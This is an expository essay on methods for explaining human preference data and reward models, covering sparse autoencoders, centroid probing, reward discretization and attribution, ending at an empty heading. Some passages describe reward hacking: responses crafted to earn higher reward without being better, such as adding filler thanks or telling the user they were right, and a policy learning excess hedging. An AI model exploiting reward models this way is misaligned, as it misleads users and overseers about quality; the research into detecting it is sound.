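In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used signed numbers in a method that explains preference data without a predefined list of attributes. They applied it to seven datasets: votes from LMArena, Reddit comments from SHP, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless), PRISM and Community Alignment (both conversations about values), PKU-SafeRLHF (which labels responses for harm), and the preference mixture behind the Tulu 3 models. They removed questions with objectively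 correct answers, such as maths and coding, because a text embedding is unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Their results therefore apply to matters of taste and judgement.

They first randomly swapped the responses within pairs and computed difference vectors with an OpenAI embedding model, which gives 1,536 numbers per response. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the difference vectors from each dataset. An SAE turns each vector into a short list of values, z₁ to z₃₂, and uses them to rebuild the vector as a sum:

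e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂,

where e is the embedding and each d is a direction that the SAE learns. Training makes the sum as close to the original as possible while keeping only about four of the 32 values different from zero in an average pair. Each direction is called a feature.

Most SAEs allow only zero or positive values, which brings the sign problem back. A value of zero could mean that neither response has the attribute or that B has it. In practice, such an SAE learned many features twice, once for each order. Movva and colleagues allowed negative values, so a single feature covers both orders.

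An SAE can give a pair of responses several features at once, whereas k-means has to put the pair in one cluster. If response A is more formal than B, uses a list and leaves out a warning, k-means either ignores two of these differences or needs a cluster for this particular combination. Five attributes, each of which can favour A, favour B or be absent, produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but an SAE needs only five features to represent them. K-means is roughly the special case of an SAE in which every pair has exactly one active feature, with a value fixed at 1.

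But allowing several numbers per pair isn't enough to make them meaningful. Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and kept the rest of the method the same. On average, only 4.9 of the 32 components received a description that reliably predicted their values on other pairs, compared with 19.6 of the 32 SAE features and 12.7 of the 32 individual embedding dimensions that varied most.

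The number of features still has to be chosen, like k in k-means. A larger SAE learns more near-duplicates but also finds attributes that a smaller one misses. On Community Alignment, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct ones from 24 to 72.

Movva and colleagues also repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another random seed and with another embedding model, and matched each feature to the most similar one in the new run. Most of the matches they print are convincing, such as two features about refusing to help with harmful or unethical behaviour. A much looser match pairs a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with one about brief answers that lack detail. Every feature has some nearest neighbour, so a match by itself is weak evidence that the same feature appeared in both runs.

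### From features to reasons for winning

To put each feature into words, a language model describes what sets the responses apart in five pairs whose values for that feature are in the top 5%. It does this five times with different examples. For each description, a second language model then picks the response that fits better in each of 300 other pairs, or picks neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these choices and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues kept the description with the highest fidelity, and dropped the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

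The average fidelity was 0.33, far from a close match. With 300 pairs and 32 features to test, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass, so it can pass even if it often fails to predict a feature's value. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs that span a range of feature values.

The features are found without using the raters' choices, so they show only how the responses in a dataset differ, and therefore which preferences the dataset could measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their participants the same instruction, but PRISM took its responses from 21 different language models, while Community Alignment used one model to write four responses with diverse values. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, the content varied and the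 style was fairly constant. Training a reward model on either dataset provides little evidence about the attributes that varied little in it, whatever the raters thought of them.

The last step relates each feature to the choices with a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit simply because it tends to occur in longer responses. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues also report how much the predicted chance of winning changes between pairs where A has more of the attribute and pairs where B does.

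They then checked how well all the features together predict the choices. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Perfect prediction is impossible because raters are inconsistent, so they trained a reward model on the same data to estimate how predictable the choices were.

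| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share across these five datasets is 67%, but that average is a poor guide to a new dataset because the features explain nearly everything predictable about LMArena votes and less than a third of it in HH-RLHF. Even the full embeddings capture only about half on HH-RLHF, so most of the loss there occurs before the SAE is applied. Some of that loss probably comes from leaving out the prompt. Adding terms that combine the prompt and response embeddings raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, although it made very little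 difference on average.

A separate check used the short explanations some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features are clearly related to the reasons people give, but the 33.3% match rate for inactive features shows how easily a short explanation can match a general description.

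### What Reddit and LMArena users chose

On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any attribute, lowering the predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points, and avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and found that the refusals were generally correct responses to toxic requests, and that users had mostly voted for the other response even when it was harmful.

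Reddit users preferred anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance by 10 points. They also preferred definitive answers (by 8 points) and informal language (by 7 points). To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues used a language model to check 10,000 pairs from each for the same attributes. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt on HH-RLHF, and an informal tone helped a lot on LMArena but was the most disliked attribute on PRISM. Developers often train one reward model on a mixture of such datasets, so whether the finished model favors or penalizes an attribute may depend on the proportions of the mixture.

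Many differences between responses don't seem to matter to raters. In an earlier version of their paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) listed 22 LMArena features with reliable descriptions, but only 7 had a statistically significant relationship with the votes. Finding a feature in the responses with an SAE therefore doesn't show that it affects raters' preferences.

A preference can also be real but easy to misread. On Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The raters probably disliked irrelevant advice rather than the subject itself. In one pair, the user asked for help building a first website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The difference vector shows that one response mentions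 sustainability, but not that the user never asked about it. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant. Running the regression separately on prompts about the environment would help to distinguish the two explanations, if there are enough such prompts.

Averages over raters hide disagreement just as averages over prompts do. The same raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. An ordinary reward model receives no information about who is asking, so it has to give a response the same score for both groups.

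The regression shows only correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. They have stronger evidence for the refusal feature, because they changed the data and retrained a reward model. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values on that feature. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. After the swap, it picked the safe response in 46.2%. The abstract reports this gain of about 37 percentage points as "+37%". Performance on the rest of the benchmark did not measurably decline.

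These pairs therefore contributed to the reward model's unsafe choices, and the SAE found them. The description of the feature may still be incomplete, because the swap also reversed every other difference between the two responses in each pair. The new reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

### Replacing the raters with the reward model

The published method explains the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues used reward models only for comparison and to test the relabelled data. But the features and their descriptions don't depend on the raters' choices, so a researcher can keep them and change the last step. The simplest way is to score both responses in each pair with the reward model and replace the raters' choice with the response that scores higher. The regression then describes what the model rewards. This approach also works on pairs that nobody has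 rated.

Comparing the two regressions would show where the model departs from the raters, but using only the winner of each pair can exaggerate the difference. Suppose raters choose the response with a list 60% of the time, and lists are the only difference that matters. A reward model that has learned this perfectly scores the response with a list higher in every pair, by a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Counting winners would therefore show the model preferring lists 100% of the time. Using its predicted probability, σ(margin), avoids this because it gives 60%, the same as the raters.

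The researcher can also predict the margin itself with an ordinary linear regression:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) ≈ α + β₁z₁ + … + β₃₂z₃₂ + γℓ.

Each β is the change in margin for a one-unit change in that feature, with the other features and length held constant. Unlike a human rater, a reward model always gives the same pair the same margin, so if the features predict the margins poorly, inconsistent choices can't be the reason. Either the embedding has lost information that the reward model uses, or the relationship between the features and the margin is more complicated than a weighted sum.

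The first problem is hard to avoid with a general-purpose embedding model, which never had to predict rewards. The reward model's own hidden state doesn't have this problem. If h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights in the linear head, then

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = w · h(x, A) − w · h(x, B) = w · [h(x, A) − h(x, B)],

where the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The difference between the hidden states therefore contains everything that determines the margin. Some researchers train SAEs on a reward model's activations for this reason, and others have tried clustering them.

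### Distance to a centroid in the hidden state

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the hidden states of whole responses rather than the differences between them. They built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model's hidden state contains information about six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The texts and labels for harmlessness come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and those for the other five come from HelpSteer. For each dimension, they froze the reward model and trained a small linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the reward head uses it.

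They report that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark correlates with the performance of a policy trained on it, at above 0.8 on every dimension. The ten reward models they tested came from two base models and were trained on between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs. More training data could easily improve both the accuracy and the policy, so the correlation doesn't show that the policy improved because the reward model had captured a particular dimension.

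Inference-time probing, their method for explaining individual rewards, uses the same labelled examples. For each dimension, they divide the examples by label, for instance into harmful and harmless, and use k-means to compute a centroid for each group, which is the average hidden state. They then measure the Euclidean distance from a new prompt and response to every centroid:

d = ‖h − c‖,

where c is the centroid. Huo and colleagues interpret a small distance as a sign that the reward relies on that dimension, and a large distance as a sign that it doesn't. For example, a response to "How to make a pipe bomb?" lies close to the harmlessness centroids, so they conclude that its reward depends mainly on harmlessness.

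This conclusion doesn't follow, as an example with a two-number hidden state shows. Suppose that the first number reflects correctness and the second reflects verbosity, and that the head has the weights w = (1, 0). The reward is then equal to the first number, and the head ignores verbosity completely. Let the centroids be (3, 0) for correct responses, (−3, 0) for incorrect ones, (0, 5) for long-winded ones and (0, −5) for concise ones. A new response has the hidden state (1, 5):

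| Centroid | Distance from (1, 5) |
|---|---|
| Long-winded (0, 5) | 1.0 |
| Correct (3, 0) | 5.4 |
| Incorrect (−3, 0) | 6.4 |
| Concise (0, −5) | 10.0 |

The method would wrongly attribute the reward to verbosity, because verbosity has the nearest centroid. Changing the second number from 5 to −5 leaves the reward at 1, while changing the first from 1 to −1 lowers it to −1. The distance treats every direction in the hidden state equally, but the reward changes only when the hidden state moves along w.

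A better test uses the head's weights, w. Since the reward is a weighted sum, w · c is the average reward of the examples behind a centroid c, apart from any constant in the head. If w · c is the same for the harmful and harmless centroids, the direction that separates them doesn't affect the reward. A difference in w · c would be more informative than the distance between the centroids, but it would still be a correlation, since the harmless examples might also be longer. If the two groups contain different prompts, the prompt offset also affects the comparison.

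Topic can explain the pipe bomb result just as well. The harmlessness centroids come from a dataset about harmful requests, and the hidden state reflects the prompt as well as the response. A question about bombs would probably be close to those centroids even if the head's output didn't depend on whether the response was harmful. Huo and colleagues group whole responses, so their method has the same problem that arose with the medical and cooking answers.

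The distances are still useful for filtering responses during training. Huo and colleagues trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and skipped any response that was more than 140 from its nearest centroid. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing language models, was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when the same number of responses were skipped at random. The gain therefore depended on which responses they skipped. A stricter threshold of 100 discarded nearly half of the responses and gave a smaller gain.

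A separate set of their runs suggests why this works. The win rate was 63.5% with two centroids per dimension and 63.0% with one, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO. A single centroid is the average of all the examples for a dimension, so it contains no information about which were harmful. Five of the six single centroids also come from the same dataset and probably lie close together. Nearly all of the gain therefore remains without the distinctions that were supposed to explain the reward. The distance probably measures how much a response resembles familiar data, and the reward model probably makes more mistakes on unfamiliar responses. If so, the distance can help identify unreliable rewards, but it doesn't explain them.

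### Grouping responses by reward

A third way to group responses is by their scores alone. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which differences in reward are too small to mean anything. One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both names are correct. Skywork V1, an open reward model, gives Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gives −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

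The usual accuracy tests mostly ask whether a reward model puts a better response above a worse one. Viswanathan and colleagues call this discriminative ability, and they add a second measure called specificity. Let u be the true quality of a response and ε a tolerance below which a difference in reward counts as a tie. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b)),

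specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b)).

A reward model can be excellent at scoring better responses higher and terrible at giving equally good responses similar scores. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and the reward equals the quality plus an error spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. Better responses then always receive higher rewards, but with a tolerance of a tenth of a step, two equally good responses count as tied only 19% of the time. A researcher who asked why one of them scored higher would usually be looking for the cause of an error. If the reward model gave the same score to everything within the same step, both measures would be perfect. This argument requires errors smaller than half a step, and the Wimbledon scores don't meet that condition, since Farah scores below a wrong answer.

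In practice the positions of the steps are unknown, so the method estimates them from how much the model's rewards vary under dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. It runs the model four times on each response and treats the reward as a normal distribution with the measured spread. It then calculates the probability that two rewards lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other. Hierarchical clustering merges responses as long as every pair within a group has a probability above a threshold p*. The method then assigns the groups consecutive whole-number rewards, from lowest to highest.

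For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 5.0, 4.2 and 3.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that Δ is 2 and p* is 0.8. The probability that two rewards differ by less than Δ is about 0.96 for the first and second responses, 0.87 for the second and third, and 0.50 for the first and third. The method merges the first two responses. Although the third is close enough to the second, it can't join them because its probability with the first is below p*. The new rewards are 2, 2 and 1.

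Both thresholds depend on the reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues set them using 13 handwritten prompts and chose a Δ of 10 for the two Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. They tested the groups on the part of RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several equally correct answers.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability (%) | Specificity (%) | Standard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
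| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Specificity rose for all four models. Discriminative ability fell slightly for the Skywork models but by more than 14 points for GRM. Standard accuracy fell much further because a prompt passes only if every correct answer scores above every wrong one, so a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer makes it a failure. After grouping, the Skywork models still scored the two answers differently in about half of the pairs of equally good answers.

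Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies on the grouped rewards. In one experiment, they built a reward model from data in which 80% of the pairs favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". The policy trained on the original rewards filled its answers with hedges and got worse at following instructions, while the policy trained on the grouped rewards hedged less and kept its accuracy.

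With the four existing reward models, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none worse by that much. But this measure missed a large drop. For Skywork V2, the average score on a maths benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 in one setting because one of the three runs collapsed, which also made the standard deviation so large that the drop didn't count. All of the policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

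The groups are a useful check on single comparisons. If two responses fall into the same group, explaining in detail why one scored slightly higher is probably not very useful. But small differences can't be ignored, because the errors that Viswanathan and colleagues describe aren't random. The preference for hedging was consistent, which is why the policy could learn it. If bold text adds 0.5 to the score of every response that uses it and Δ is 10, the bonus won't change the grouping in most pairs, but it would show clearly in the average margin over a thousand pairs. A researcher looking for biases should therefore average the original margins first, and may find the clearest examples among responses that the grouping treats as equally good.

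## Features inside the reward model

Access to a reward model's weights gives a researcher an exact equation for the last step of the computation. If h and w are again the final hidden state and the head's weights, and b is a constant, then

r = w · h + b.

If h is a sum of parts, h = p₁ + p₂ + …, then the reward is w · p₁ + w · p₂ + … + b, so each part adds to or subtracts from the reward by a known amount. *IR³* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking, uses this to split a single reward into contributions from named features.

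In a made-up example with a hidden state of three numbers, the head has the weights w = (2, −1, 1), and the state is a sum of three features. Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation, which is how strongly it is present. Its share of the reward is the activation times w · d. Responses A and B both answer a cooking question:

| Feature | Direction d | w · d | Activation in A | Activation in B | Share of A's reward | Share of B's reward | Share of the margin |
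|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Apology | (0, 1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Cooking | (0, 1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Response A's reward is 3.5 higher than the other response's, with 2.0 of that margin coming from the worked example and 1.5 from apologising less. The cooking feature has the highest activation in both responses, but it adds 2.0 to each reward and so doesn't affect the margin. Because it acts as part of the prompt offset, shares of a margin are easier to interpret than shares of a single reward.

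Splitting the hidden state along any set of directions, even random ones, gives shares that add up exactly, so the exact sum is no evidence that the features mean anything. Whether they do depends on how the researcher finds them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Movva and colleagues' sparse autoencoder learned 32 features from difference vectors. Autoencoders for hidden states usually learn tens of thousands. A common type, the TopK autoencoder, has an encoder that turns the hidden state x into a list of activations z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from them:

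z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

W_enc and W_dec are learned tables of weights, and b_pre is a learned list of constants. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, as in the example. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another common type, which sets negative activations to zero and adds a penalty, λ Σ zᵢ, to the loss. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

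When the autoencoder reads the last hidden state, feature i contributes zᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the reward, and the part of the reward that no feature accounts for is w · (x − x̂), apart from constants. The usual loss weights errors equally in every direction, although only the part of the error along w changes the reward. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the hidden state well but the reward badly. *IR³* adds a second term to the loss to penalize the error along w.

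Many researchers train the autoencoder on an earlier layer instead. The later layers then transform each feature before it reaches the head, so w · dᵢ no longer gives its effect. To measure the effect directly, researchers use ablation. They subtract zᵢdᵢ from the hidden state x, run the remaining layers and measure the change in reward. Because this takes a separate run for every feature, they often first estimate the effects with attribution patching. Removing feature i should lower the reward by about zᵢ(g · dᵢ), where g is the gradient of the reward (how much the reward changes for a small change in each number in x). At the last hidden state, g equals w, so the estimate is the same as the share from the table.

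As with difference vectors, a person or a language model describes a feature from the texts in which it is most active. The description covers when the feature is active, and ablation measures the feature's effect on the reward, so either can be wrong even if the other is right.

### An early attempt in 2024

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) was an early application of sparse autoencoders to a reward model. Riggs and Brinkmann trained autoencoders on six layers of a model with about 7 billion parameters, which had been trained on HH-RLHF, and got about 32,000 features per layer. From about 155,000 preference pairs, they selected the 2,000 with the largest reward differences, used attribution patching to pick the 300 most important features, and ablated those one at a time.

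Some features had a large effect on the reward. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for URLs and for repeated text. Riggs used the features to write responses that earned a higher reward without being better. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and so did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

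Ablating features rarely accounted for the whole change in reward. Removing three features for "You're right" and "I stand corrected" lowered the inflated reward, but not to the level of the plain answer. For repeated text, a search found another feature, active on the punctuation after the repetition, and removing both features accounted for more of the reward difference. An autoencoder can spread one property over several features like this, so the effect of a single feature may understate the effect of the property. Features for film titles and famous people had looked important, but Riggs couldn't use them to write responses that changed the reward as expected. The autoencoders on later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the hidden states less accurately, although those layers are closest to the reward.

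A reader of the post counted how often these phrases occur in the training data. Raters rejected the response containing "https://" in 940 (83%) of the 1,139 pairs where only one response contained it. They rejected the response containing "I don't know" in 58% of the equivalent pairs. The raters' choices are therefore an obvious source of the penalty on URLs. The counts don't show how the model handles the 199 pairs in which raters preferred the response with the URL. Other features may outweigh the penalty there, or the model may get those pairs wrong. Riggs considered the reward model poor and thought one from the ChatGPT era would be unlikely to have such crude faults.

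### Selecting training data by its features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety and tested them by changing the data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about harmful requests. Their autoencoder was placed three quarters of the way through the network and had 16,384 features, with up to 64 active at once. They applied it only to the last token of each sentence, on the theory that abstract properties show up there rather than at individual words.

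They scored each feature by

s = (a₊ − a₋) / (a₊ + a₋ + C),

where a₊ and a₋ are its total activations over the chosen and the rejected responses. C is the average of a₊ + a₋ over all features, and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got the highest rating. A preference pair scored highly if, per token, the features typical of chosen responses were much more active in its chosen response than in its rejected one, and the features typical of rejected responses were much less active.

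To test the scores, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model. For comparison, they did the same with random pairs and with the pairs that had the largest reward margins. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench for the smaller model, with 5% of pairs swapped:

| Pairs swapped | Safety (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
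| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest margins | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Highest feature scores | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Scoring pairs by these features identified the ones that matter for safety and little else. Swapping just 0.5% of pairs by feature score lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%, while swapping random pairs had no clear effect. Dropping the lowest-scoring pairs raised safety accuracy, but by much less than swapping lowered it. Dropping 4% worked best, raising safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. The other rates tested raised it by between about half a point and one point.

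This is good evidence that the features can sort training data, but weak evidence about why the original reward model gave its scores. The procedure uses neither the head's weights nor an ablation, so a feature could separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly and still have no effect on the reward. The comparison with random pairs and large margins also omits the simpler alternative of having a language model pick the pairs most clearly about safety. Movva and colleagues made a similar swap using features from an ordinary text embedding, without looking inside a reward model.

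The top-ranked feature also shows how a description can mislead. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s is 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active over the chosen responses as over the rejected ones, the opposite of what a reader would expect from the description. Perhaps the feature is active when a response discusses discrimination in order to reject it, and GPT-4o identified the subject but not the response's stance on it.

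### Building the features into the model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the leftover error by making the head read the features directly. They train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discard all later layers, and put a linear head on the activations:

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ.

The resulting model, SARM, trains on preference pairs in the usual way, with the encoder frozen. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. The reward is exactly the sum of the active features' contributions.

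A sum of 192 terms is still a lot to read, and some of the descriptions fit their features better than others. Feature 17289, with a weight of −0.00088, is active on offers to steal credit card details and on advice to delete evidence of hacking, which fits its description as harmful actions and advice. Feature 60427, with a weight of +0.00071, is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of the three texts printed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The label "helpful closing remarks" would fit that text better, and a policy could learn to add such remarks without becoming more ethical.

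Training may also change what the features respond to. The encoder stays fixed, but the layers below it continue to learn, and the loss no longer requires the activations to rebuild the hidden state. Descriptions from the original autoencoder might therefore not fit. Zhang and colleagues sensibly write theirs after this training, from texts that activate the features in the finished model.

They tested control by multiplying the head weight wᵢ of one safety feature by a constant. The rewards of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the rewards of everything else in RewardBench 2 hardly moved. Changing wᵢ must alter the reward wherever the feature is active, so the informative result is that the feature, which they had chosen on another dataset, was still active mainly on the intended answers. But "everything else" combines bad answers to safety prompts with answers to all other prompts.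 If the bad answers also gained reward, the larger group could hide the increase, and the margins on safety prompts would change less than the plot suggests.

Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the overall score on RewardBench 2 from 73.6 to 68.4. An encoder trained on every token, instead of the last token of each sentence, scored 71.5. The learned features therefore help the model rank responses, although 68.4 is high for a model with random features, which are unlikely to be interpretable.

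SparseRM shows an even smaller gap. Liu and colleagues start from public autoencoders for ordinary language models, select the 128 features most typical of chosen responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones, and compute the dot product of the hidden state with each of the 256 directions. A small network turns these numbers into a reward. It needs only about 1,000 preference pairs for training and under 1% of the trainable parameters of the usual reward models. They compared several inputs to this network on a 9-billion-parameter model, using two safety datasets and one about truthfulness:

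| Input to the reward network | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Selected feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random, unnamed directions come within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones, so high accuracy can't show that the named features are the reason for the scores. The selected directions beat the whole hidden state by 0.3 to 1.2 points when Liu and colleagues used the reward model to filter data for training a policy. They attribute this small advantage to features that are more reliable on text the policy writes itself. SparseRM doesn't divide its reward into shares as SARM does, because the network after the dot products isn't linear.

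SparseRM leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the small network, so public autoencoders still apply. Training an ordinary reward model also changes the language model, but Riggs suspected that most of the features the reward model uses existed before that training. *SteerRM* (2026) supports this with features for formatting, such as list markers, headings and code blocks. The method finds them in one Skywork reward model and suppresses the same features in five others built on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on hard pairs improved, but accuracy on easy pairs fell, and by more than when each model used its own features. The models evidently share the features but weight them differently, so a feature's description may carry over from one reward model to another, but its effect on the reward has to be measured again.

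### Attribution and patching

A share of the reward is a form of attribution because it assigns part of the score to part of the computation. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, asked whether attribution also identifies the parts that the score depends on. His software library applies attribution to the blocks of the network rather than to features. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state, so in a model with 32 layers the final state is the sum of the starting embedding and 64 block outputs. Each output has a share of the reward.

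Nadaf analyzed two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (the predecessor of Skywork V2), each on about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench. In the attribution results, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category he lists. In the Skywork model, the difference between the two responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers.

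He then compared attribution with activation patching, which replaces a block's output for the preferred response with its output for the other response, reruns the rest of the network and measures the change in reward. If attribution identified the blocks that matter, the two rankings of the 64 blocks should agree. The table gives their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

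| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The abstract gives these averages right after mentioning 695 pairs, but each correlation comes from a single pair, so the comparison covers only six cases. Patching all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair, while attribution took ten seconds. Nadaf acknowledges the small sample and treats the individual numbers as rough.

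Attribution and patching also measure different things. Suppose the head gives little weight to an early block's output, so the block's share of the reward is only 0.1, but a later block uses that output to add 5.0. Attribution gives the early block almost no credit, although removing it would lower the reward by 5.1. Removing the later block might change little if another block compensates. Nadaf explains his results this way. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest share, 5.6, but patching the first one had the largest effect, 30.3.

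The reward change of 30.3 is suspiciously large, because a patch that turned one response into the other would change the reward only by the pair's margin, which averaged 6.4 on the helpfulness pairs. The patched network was probably processing a mixture unlike any real text. Nadaf lists such unnatural states as an unsolved problem with patching, so patching isn't a perfect standard for judging attribution either.

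Nadaf's result is mainly a reason not to treat a block's share of the reward as the effect of removing that block. It doesn't directly test the shares of autoencoder features. Removing a feature at the last hidden state does change the reward by that feature's share, apart from any rescaling before the head. The shares don't show what caused the feature to be active, which is the harder question. *reward-lens* includes code for training autoencoders, but Nadaf hasn't yet run that experiment.

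### Different names for similar scores

Nadaf also computed directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of texts and compared each with w. In Skywork, all six pointed partly in the same direction as w. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. It would be odd for a reward model to reward both, so the two directions probably include something else that the model rewards. As a causal test, he added each direction to the hidden state and found that the reward rose linearly. But each slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, which is what the dot product would produce if he added the direction just before the head. In that case, the test repeats the cosine in other units and provides little new evidence.

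Names that the developer assigns before training have a similar problem. ArmoRM has 19 outputs with names such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and honesty, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. In an informal, unreviewed forum analysis of 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, the 19 outputs fell into about five correlated groups. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, so having both scores was little more informative than having one. Safety and honesty correlated at 0.86.

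Outputs can be correlated without using the same criterion, since correct answers, for example, are usually more helpful. The analysis also pooled responses to different prompts, so prompts that raise or lower all the outputs together would inflate the correlations. The weights for the 19 outputs were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that much of the correlation comes from the responses and how the hidden state represents them.

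Pairs that differ mainly in one quality provide a better test. On 200 HelpSteer2 pairs whose human ratings differed by at least two points on helpfulness and at most one on the other qualities, the helpfulness output favoured the more helpful response 67% of the time, and the safety output did so 71% of the time. On similar pairs for verbosity, the verbosity output was right 95% of the time. The verbosity output therefore fits its name much better than the helpfulness output does, but the list of 19 names doesn't show this.

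### Compared with reading examples

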